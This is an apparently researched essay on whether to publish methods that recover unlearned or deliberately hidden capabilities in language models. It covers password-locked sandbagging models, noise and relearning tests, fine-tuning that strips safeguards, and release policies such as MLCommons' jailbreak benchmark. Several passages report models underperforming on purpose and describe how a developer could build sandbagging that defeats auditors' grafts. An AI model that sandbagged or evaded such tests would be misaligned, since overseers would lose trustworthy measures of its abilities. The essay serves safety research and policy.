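| Fine-tuning service | Relearning, on data the provider accepts | Yes, for all users |
| Open weights | Noise, steering and relearning | Not in existing copies |
| Stolen weights | Noise, steering and relearning | Not in the stolen copy |

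When users can only send prompts, the published methods mostly help the developer, who can run them on its own servers and respond to what it finds. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes one such response. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Attackers gain a little if someone publishes a successful recovery on a model that users can only prompt, because they learn that the knowledge is still there and that a good enough jailbreak could reach it.

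A fine-tuning service gives attackers more options. They can't add noise to the model's weights or steer its activations, but they can retrain it to restore a capability. The attacker in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) can choose only the training examples, not how the training works. Providers run classifiers over the uploaded examples and reject sets with too much flagged content, according to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025).

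This screening has gaps. Casper and colleagues note that several published tampering studies used fine-tuning services, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that ordinary, harmless datasets can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. But the retrained model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can test it before the customer uses it and can change the rules for everyone when a new paper reveals a weakness. Published methods should therefore help checkers more than attackers, as long as the provider reads the papers and acts on them.

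With open weights, attackers can use all three methods and switch off any filters that came with the model, and the developer can't take the weights back. Casper and colleagues compare GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025 and that people download more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop offering gpt-oss-120b, but people could still use and share the copies they have. A recovery method published a year after a release works on all of those copies, while the developer's improvements can only go into the next model.

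Most of the benefit to checkers therefore comes before release. OpenAI assessed how well gpt-oss-120b would resist tampering before publishing the weights. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology, and other leading open-weight models performed comparably. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that developers must set their safety margin differently for open weights, because they can't use most of the protections they could apply to a hosted model. To choose that margin sensibly, a developer needs to know which capabilities the best recovery methods can restore.

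For stolen weights, we can only reason from the framework. A thief has the same technical access as someone who downloads an open model, and avoids the developer's filters, which stay on its servers. But few people could steal the weights of a well-guarded model, and those who could would probably know how to fine-tune it, so they would learn little from a paper on recovery. Such a paper would be more useful to attackers if the thief posted the weights online, where less skilled people could get them.

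Unlearning matters more in the case of theft than filters do, because its effects travel with the weights. A developer who relies on it as protection needs to know whether it would survive relearning, and outsiders can't test a closed model's weights on the developer's behalf. Published methods help the developer to run that test. (If the thief also takes the version from before unlearning, there is nothing to recover.)

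### Does a new method add anything?

Researchers who publish recovery methods often argue that attackers already have an easier option. Tan and colleagues make this case in the ethical statement of their August 2026 paper on grafts. Both grafts need access to the model's internal state, which in practice means having the weights, and anyone with the weights can already bring out hidden abilities by fine-tuning. Their tests contain no hazardous knowledge. They conclude that publishing is a net benefit to safety research.

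The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of research on AI risks, says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo the techniques for making open-weight models resist misuse. Casper and colleagues add that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Someone who only wants a model that doesn't refuse can download one, although this wouldn't restore knowledge that a developer had unlearned.

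Shevlane and Dafoe would give the argument less weight. They take into account what attackers could discover themselves or learn from one another, but they don't want researchers to justify publishing a paper by saying it adds little to the existing literature. If every author does this, each paper can seem harmless compared with the one before, while the papers together make an attack much easier. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. Their objection partly applies to Tan and colleagues' argument. Attackers would know about fine-tuning without any research on sandbagging, but the discovery that a single example can unlock a password-locked model came from the same published literature.

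A more concrete test is whether a new method lowers the cost, the data or the skill that an attacker needs.

Noise and steering save attackers very little computing power, because fine-tuning already needs so little. Tan and colleagues ran all their experiments, including training the locked models, on one graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. Fine-tuning attacks on unlearned models of similar size needed at most 16 steps to undo much of the unlearning. The saving could be larger for a very big model, because training takes far more memory than running the model.

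Data is a bigger obstacle, because someone who wants hazardous knowledge from a model usually doesn't have the correct answers to train it on. Adding noise requires only a test with an answer key, but it has worked badly on long answers. The reference graft needs examples of the model answering honestly. Tan and colleagues found that their context graft doesn't need stored internal data from the right password. Data from a password of the same form with the wrong digits restored the locked ability just as fully, and leaving out the marks around the password still gave 60% to 70% recovery. This could help an auditor who has guessed the form of a password but not the password itself. It doesn't help recover unlearned abilities, because an unlearned model doesn't have a password.

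Relearning research has probably done the most to reduce the amount of data an attacker needs. Retraining a model on some unlearned facts can bring back others, so an attacker could start from incomplete knowledge. But the same finding gave developers their best evidence that the facts were still in the model, and it is hard to see how researchers could have shared that evidence with developers without also revealing the method to everyone else.

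Steering takes more skill than fine-tuning because it requires working with a model's activations, while fine-tuning has well-developed standard tools. Compression, which requires no knowledge of AI safety, has also undone some unlearning. A convenient program would probably enable more attackers than another paper would.

For open-weight models with today's usual safeguards, papers on noise and steering appear to give attackers very little, and papers on relearning give them somewhat more. Both kinds of paper help checkers more than attackers if developers use the methods before releasing a model. The balance is less favorable to checkers when a method works only on models already in circulation.

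The case for publishing also gets weaker as safeguards improve. Tan and colleagues can point to fine-tuning as a method attackers already have, because it works on the locks they study. If a developer found a form of unlearning that resisted fine-tuning, and someone then found a way around it, attackers would have no older method that worked. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so protection against tampering can only make tampering laborious. A new attack that took little effort would remove most of that protection.

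### Helping someone hide a capability

Tan and colleagues also acknowledge in their ethical statement that a bad actor could use their account of how sandbagging works to train sandbagging that resists the grafts, a risk unrelated to restoring knowledge. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, this is a problem of transferability, meaning that people can use defensive knowledge for attacks. Their example is Grover, a model that generated fake news and came with a detector for it. When Grover's creators discarded the articles that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the detector was also trained on many of them.

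The attacker here would be a developer who wants to mislead an auditor. Such a developer could try to build a model in which the same layers produce the signal to underperform and determine the answer, since this arrangement defeats the reference graft in circuit-broken models. Auditors can use the same information by also trying fine-tuning when a graft fails. They are a fairly small group who can change their methods quickly, so this weakness in their tests is easier to fix than a flaw in millions of downloaded copies of a model.

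Tan and colleagues say that their training recipes only weaken a model, so none of the models they release is more capable than its public original. This is true, but it doesn't address the risk they have just described, which is that a company could apply a sandbagging recipe to its own powerful model and then persuade an auditor that the model was weak. Few companies have such models, and most of those that do could probably work out a recipe without help. This is a better reason to expect limited harm from publication than the weakness of the released models.

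### The older argument about interpretability

Steering and probes belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers in that field were debating openness before most of these methods existed.

Hobbhahn (2022), in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, argues that interpretability work usually does more for safety than for making AI more powerful. He draws an analogy to biosecurity, where researchers who create a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine will certainly have the virus but may not get the vaccine. Developing a vaccine against a whole family of viruses doesn't require creating a new virus, and he thinks interpretability is closer to that. Its tools work on models of any strength, and developers can use them during training, before deployment. Many findings also carry over from one type of network to another.

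Hobbhahn mainly argues that someone who finds a dangerous mechanism inside a model can act on it immediately, for instance by shutting the model down, while someone who wants a more capable model still has to invent the improvement after making a discovery. He adds that developers can raise performance by trial and error, but that making sure an AI system has learned the right goals probably requires understanding it. He accepts that a detailed explanation of one narrow phenomenon may give defenders almost no advantage, and he suggests sharing some results only with a select group.

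The argument that an attacker would still have work to do applies to a probe, which leaves the model unchanged, but not to relearning or adding noise, because a successful test with either method itself produces the more capable model. When the test is for hazardous knowledge, relearning looks uncomfortably like creating the danger it is meant to detect.

Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, also supports interpretability research, but he asks researchers to keep their findings private when these could significantly advance what AI systems can do. He guessed that the field was not yet close to such findings and that closing it would slow its growth. He also expected the field to find serious capability improvements before it had done enough for safety. He proposes a network across organisations whose members share freely with one another and promise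 not to use what they learn to build more powerful AI. He considers open research aimed directly at greater capability a much more urgent problem.

He concedes that secrecy slows research. One reader replied that he still underestimates how much, because interpretability tools improve as other software does, through thousands of people using them and fixing small faults. The history of recovery methods gives this reply some support. A different team, running its own auditing game, showed that noise can raise the scores of models that aren't sandbagging. If the method had stayed within a closed group, evaluators might have overestimated its reliability for longer.

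Another reader, commenting on Hobbhahn's post, worried that an AI system trained on the internet would know how every published tool works and what its creators expect to see. Nobody has shown a model using such knowledge to evade a noise or relearning test. This would be a more serious concern for models that decide for themselves to sandbag than for unlearned ones, which don't need to recognise a test.

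Hobbhahn and Soares are both concerned mainly with discoveries that would make AI more capable in general. Someone who restores unlearned knowledge in an old open-weight model may cause harm without advancing the field, so neither argument settles whether to publish a recovery method. Noise injection raises both concerns, because almost the same search through random changes can also improve ordinary models.

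### From a restored score to real harm

Most studies of recovered hazardous knowledge report a multiple-choice score, which doesn't measure whether a person with the recovered model could do anything dangerous with it. An experiment with people is a better way to study that.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stand in for stages of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the companies' safety classifiers, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came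 from.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance (p = 0.759). People with AI models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant in the full group. They also got further before stopping, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

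When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have been no help or may have more than doubled the chance of success. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but far fewer did, so the trial was too small to give a more precise estimate. They calculate that with so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

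On computer-based tests the effect was much larger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took many hours. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who could only search the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert score for comparison. The models were from about the same period as those in the laboratory trial, but the people and problems were different, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 isn't a measurement. It is still a strong reason not to treat a test score as a forecast of what someone could do in a laboratory.

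Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A restored WMDP score is therefore weaker evidence of real harm than either of these results, because no person has yet tried to use the model. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If that is typical, a novice may not need a recovery method, though an attacker would still need one to get knowledge the developer had unlearned.

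The laboratory trial's limits mean its results could overstate or understate the risk. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did the stages as separate tasks and never had to obtain their own materials, so a real project would be harder. But they had only four hours of training in using AI and none of the specialised biology tools that have appeared since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

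A later joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND suggests that the models themselves were part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having made the right choices at the planning stage. Only 12 of them, about 21%, succeeded, which made practical inexperience look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a workable plan, so the success rate at the practical stage could be as high as 41%. They report that the models often gave wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

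Future trials could therefore find a larger effect. There appears to be no published laboratory trial with 2026 models, and their effect can't be inferred from the mid-2025 result. That trial didn't measure the effect of recovered models either, since participants used the strongest commercial systems of the time and most recovery experiments use small open models. A restored model with eight billion parameters would probably have helped the participants less.

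That comparison won't stay favourable for long. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are six to twelve months behind the best closed ones, which would put the open models of mid-2026 at about the level of those in the trial. A recovery method published now will also be available to people who download later open models. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to judge a line of work by the models and methods that will follow from it, not by the weaknesses of the current model.

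## What do researchers and developers publish or withhold?

Most researchers who recover hidden capabilities publish their methods, and many also release code or models. A useful way to judge a release is by whether it gives people an ability they couldn't already get. Some very open releases look fairly safe by that standard, and some cautious ones protect less than they appear to.

### Code and models that anyone can download

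Tice and colleagues published their code for noise injection with the paper, along with the prompts they had used to make models underperform. They present the method as a practical tool for evaluation and oversight. They argue that it takes less work than exposing sandbagging by fine-tuning, which requires a new training set for each subject, because it needs no training data.

The noise code is a general procedure for altering weights, so it contains no hazardous knowledge, but people can use it on a model that does. One model the team tested was a seven-billion-parameter Mistral with a password lock on the WMDP questions. Noise raised its score to about 3.1 times the locked baseline, compared with 1.01 times when the prompt included the password. Like other improvement ratios, this doesn't show how much useful knowledge came back.

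Taylor and colleagues publicly released the models from the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, including those from the trial game, along with selected transcripts and a web demonstration in which visitors play the auditor. They call for more research on detecting sandbagging, and other teams can test new methods on the models.

The paper also reveals the passwords. Oak's password is indenting the list of available tools by two spaces instead of the usual four, which improves its performance on the hacking exercises. Anyone can now check that the model has the ability it was trained to hide, but nobody who has read the paper can play the final game blind again. Taylor and colleagues warn that success by people who already know the answers is not strong evidence that a method would work in a real audit. A new blind test would need models whose secrets the builders keep until the test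 is over.

Cedar and Oak carry little risk of leaking hazardous knowledge. To teach them to underperform, the red team trained Cedar on school mathematics, ordinary conversations and educational web pages, and Oak on invented prompts that resembled hacking exercises. Both models came from Llama 3.3 70B, which people can already download and which was not trained to sandbag. Even with its password, Oak does worse than Llama on the hacking exercises, so an attacker would gain nothing by unlocking it.

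The release by Che and colleagues looks more alarming. They published 64 models that had unlearned dual-use biology, meaning biology with both legitimate and harmful uses. They say the release is for further research, and they hope it will help others understand why some suppression is weak and some is robust. In their impact statement, they say that more rigorous evaluations are valuable for managing risk, but they don't discuss misuse.

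The team's own attacks brought back much of the targeted knowledge, as far as WMDP can measure it, so that knowledge is still in these models. But all 64 started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which anyone can also download. Without any attack, the original scores about as well on the WMDP biology questions as the most fully recovered unlearned model, so someone who wanted the knowledge would save effort by starting with the original.

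That defence works only because the original model was already public. If a company applied the same eight methods to a powerful closed model and released the resulting models, every successful relearning attack would give the public a new capability. A developer considering such a release should assume that someone will recover the knowledge, and decide whether it would publish the model with that knowledge restored.

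The published results of these experiments cover a prompt-based attack developed by the UK AI Security Institute, but the attack itself was withheld. Only the authors affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. This let it stand in for an attack that an evaluator had never seen, so the team could check whether fine-tuning results would predict how well it worked.

### Restricting the most sensitive part

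Some projects publish most of their material and restrict the rest. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether a model's activations still show signs of hazardous content when the model refuses a biology request. The tool was built largely over a hackathon weekend, the evidence for it is preliminary, and the internal measurements cover only Google's Gemma models.

The project uses 75 prompts in three groups: 23 about harmless biology, 30 about dual-use biology and 22 close to hazardous subjects. DeLeeuw published the first two groups under a licence that allows almost any use. To see the third, a person has to sign a statement accepting the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights. The version DeLeeuw chose also forbids use in weapons systems.

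DeLeeuw rejected the usual open-source licences because they put no enforceable limits on how people use the software. Under the Hippocratic License, a person who misused the tool could face a civil claim. That risk might make a company or a university more careful, but it's unlikely to stop someone who is planning a serious crime.

The restriction also does little to stop an attacker from using the tool's scores as feedback while searching for wording that gets past a model's refusals, which is the danger DeLeeuw identifies. The code and three sparse autoencoders trained for the project are public, so an attacker could use them with new prompts and would not need the 22 restricted ones. A public dashboard also gives scores for all 75 prompts, although DeLeeuw says the public repository leaves out the text of the hazardous ones.

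DeLeeuw did not consider the project's findings secret. For example, ordinary testing could have revealed that some models' refusals depended heavily on how a prompt was formatted. But DeLeeuw recommends that anyone who in future finds a new mechanism that attackers could exploit, such as a direction in the activations that can be suppressed to disable refusals, tell the model's developer before publishing.

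This is the usual practice in computer security, but the five models in DeLeeuw's study all have open weights, so a warning could improve only later versions. The example also has a precedent in a 2024 paper, cited by DeLeeuw, in which Arditi and colleagues described such a direction in several families of open-weight models. Researchers who follow the rule would have to decide how different a finding must be from published work before it counts as new.

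### Publishing totals instead of details

A benchmark for jailbreaks has a stricter release policy. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that maintains AI benchmarks, used known jailbreaks to test eight open-weight models. The tests use only prompts, so they don't alter a model as adding noise or relearning does. But as with those methods, a detailed report of a weakness can help people exploit it.

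*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for withholding details. Publishing the prompts and templates would make misuse easier. Developers could also train their models on the published test and get better scores without making the models any safer, which would be a problem even if every question were harmless. The policy divides the material as follows.

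| Material | Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each model | Overall grade and loss of safety under attack | Results by hazard or by type of attack |
| Results for each hazard or type of attack | Averages across all the models | The individual prompts and responses |
| Attacks | Broad categories | Exact prompts, templates, code and the choice of attacks |
| Automated grading | Main stages, scoring rules and error rates | Component models, prompts and decision thresholds |

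The policy also allows the publication of examples from which the dangerous details have been removed.

Maple and colleagues treat each decision to publish as irreversible, and they judge material by the worst harm that could realistically follow, not the typical harm. For each hazard, they consider how severe and widespread the harm could be and whether it could be undone. They also ask whether the content has a lawful use, how skilled the likely attackers are, and whether those attackers mainly lack information or physical materials. If they mainly lack materials, a model that has recovered hazardous knowledge will help them less than its test score suggests.

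These questions led to different plans for two very sensitive subjects, since even on such subjects not every result is useful to an attacker. For weapons that could kill indiscriminately, Maple and colleagues never expect to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the models. Child sexual exploitation received the same scrutiny, and it is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. But child-safety experts told the team that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to such abuse, and the team expects to publish them in a later version.

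For now, MLCommons withholds the results for individual models on every hazard because they aren't accurate enough. One of its members proposed publishing such sensitive figures only with a margin of error, and the team agreed. The first version of the test can't meet that condition because its automated grader still makes too many mistakes and it had only 24 starting prompts for each hazard.

The same condition would be sensible for research on unlearning, where some results come from a few dozen questions. A report that a named model has kept its hazardous knowledge can damage the developer's reputation and lead attackers to the model. If the report is wrong, the damage to the developer's reputation is undeserved. A mistaken report that the knowledge is gone may be worse, because the developer could then release a dangerous model.

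Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to find. MLCommons reserves its full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and one member organisation has reviewed how the attacks were implemented. But a member is not fully independent, and a few reviewers will probably miss mistakes that more readers would catch. By contrast, anyone with suitable computers can rerun the attacks on the 64 models that Che and colleagues released.

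Before publishing, Maple and colleagues sent preliminary results and the proposed policy to members of their working group and to outside experts. Under the rules they followed, the provider of an open-weight model could refuse publication only if the model's licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none of the licences or terms did. They intend to revisit the policy for the next version.

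Researchers studying whether models can relearn hazardous knowledge could divide their material in much the same way. They could publish the study's purpose, its general design and how much accuracy the model lost under each unlearning method and regained after relearning, but give the training material and settings only to reviewers. They could also publish a complete version that uses harmless facts, so that everyone else could check the method. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers about the hazardous version, because a method can behave differently on the two kinds of knowledge.

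### Sharing results but not methods

Governments and companies face the same choice when they decide what to tell one another. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and researchers from several Chinese institutions. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the resulting priorities, which reflect the participants' personal views, not those of their employers.

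The document identifies "areas of mutual interest", where even competitors would benefit from sharing information. It compares them to aviation safety, on which Boeing and Airbus cooperate even though they compete for customers. These areas include some testing for dangerous capabilities. A company or country that discovers that a new system could help criminals around the world may want to warn others so they can prepare.

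Song and colleagues are more cautious about methods that bring out further dangerous capabilities instead of only measuring them, and warn that sharing such methods could be sensitive. Measuring a capability is easy to separate from bringing it out when a tester only asks a model questions, but not when the test uses relearning, because a successful test itself produces a more capable model. Testers could share the result without the method, but the recipients would then have to trust a claim they couldn't check.

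The same part of the document lists two research priorities: better ways to elicit harmful capabilities, and ways to infer that a suppressed capability exists using few resources. Progress on the second would ease the conflict, since researchers could share a method that detects a hidden ability without restoring it. Current methods of this kind are unreliable, as the deception probes in the auditing game showed.

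Another of the document's proposals would let outside evaluators test a model without direct access to its weights, and without the developer knowing exactly which tests they were running. A noise test could fit this arrangement fairly well, because the tester doesn't need to see the weights. But the proposal doesn't specify how much access each kind of test requires, and it can't protect a model whose weights are already public.

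### Deciding case by case

Interpretability researchers have debated a more flexible approach, called differential publishing. A team first estimates how much a finding would help make AI safer and how much it would help make AI more powerful. If the finding could contribute a lot to making AI more powerful, the team initially shares the work only with a few trusted people and organisations. Otherwise, the team publishes it widely. The team can also choose something in between, such as a technical blog post, which usually reaches far fewer people than a paper promoted on social media.

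Supporters of this approach think a few decisions will account for most of the good or harm. A team that has published five minor findings without trouble has therefore learned little about whether publishing a major one would be safe.

Some critics object that the approach gives too much weight to small risks. They argue that few people study how models work compared with the number trying to make them stronger, so publishing helps a small field grow, while secrecy could discourage newcomers. Other critics doubt that anyone can sort findings in advance, because a better understanding of a model tends to help both safety and capability. Some researchers, by contrast, believe the field already publishes too much.

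Another objection is that work too dangerous to publish may often be too dangerous to do. This seems especially relevant to recovering hazardous knowledge, because by the time a team decides what to publish, it has already created the more dangerous model, which someone could steal or leak. The team can avoid much of this risk by developing the method on harmless facts and testing hazardous knowledge only when a particular safety decision depends on the answer.

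Sharing a finding with a small group before publishing it is most useful when someone in the group can act on it, as the developer of a closed model could. Delaying publication wouldn't protect existing copies of an open-weight model, but it could still be worthwhile if it stopped another developer from releasing a model with the same weakness.

### Testing before the weights become public

Recovery tests can help most before an open-weight model is released, while its developer can still withhold it, but developers haven't always used them. Che and colleagues note that the safety tests Meta reported running before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include attacks that alter a model's weights or activations, although anyone who downloaded the models could carry them out.

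OpenAI did run this kind of test before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. It wanted to estimate the worst that a skilled attacker could do with the weights, so it fine-tuned the models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. This training could teach the models new skills as well as unlock hidden ones. That makes the test more useful for a release decision, because an attacker could use either kind of skill.

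The fine-tuned models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. They may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open-weight models, but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI said that these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. It described its approach and published the scores, but did not release the fine-tuned models.

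It was reasonable for OpenAI to keep those models private, even though Che and colleagues had released theirs. OpenAI had trained its test models to be more dangerous than the version it planned to release, so an attacker who obtained them could have skipped much of that work. The 64 unlearned models that Che and colleagues released contained no more knowledge than a public original.

OpenAI's comparison with o3 relates the model to a fixed level of risk, while its comparison with other open-weight models shows only how much risk one more release would add. If every developer relied on the second comparison, each could release a model slightly stronger than the last, and the total risk could become large without any single release seeming important. Shevlane and Dafoe object similarly to researchers who defend each paper by saying it adds little to earlier ones.

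Meta's 2026 assessment of its Code World Model also compared the model's WMDP scores with those of a model people could already download. On their own, such scores are weaker evidence than OpenAI's test, because they don't show what the model could do after an attacker fine-tuned it.

Even a thorough test before release can use only the methods known at the time, so a developer that releases weights needs some margin between the worst result in its tests and the level of capability it considers unacceptable. It is hard to say how large that margin should be, for the same reason.
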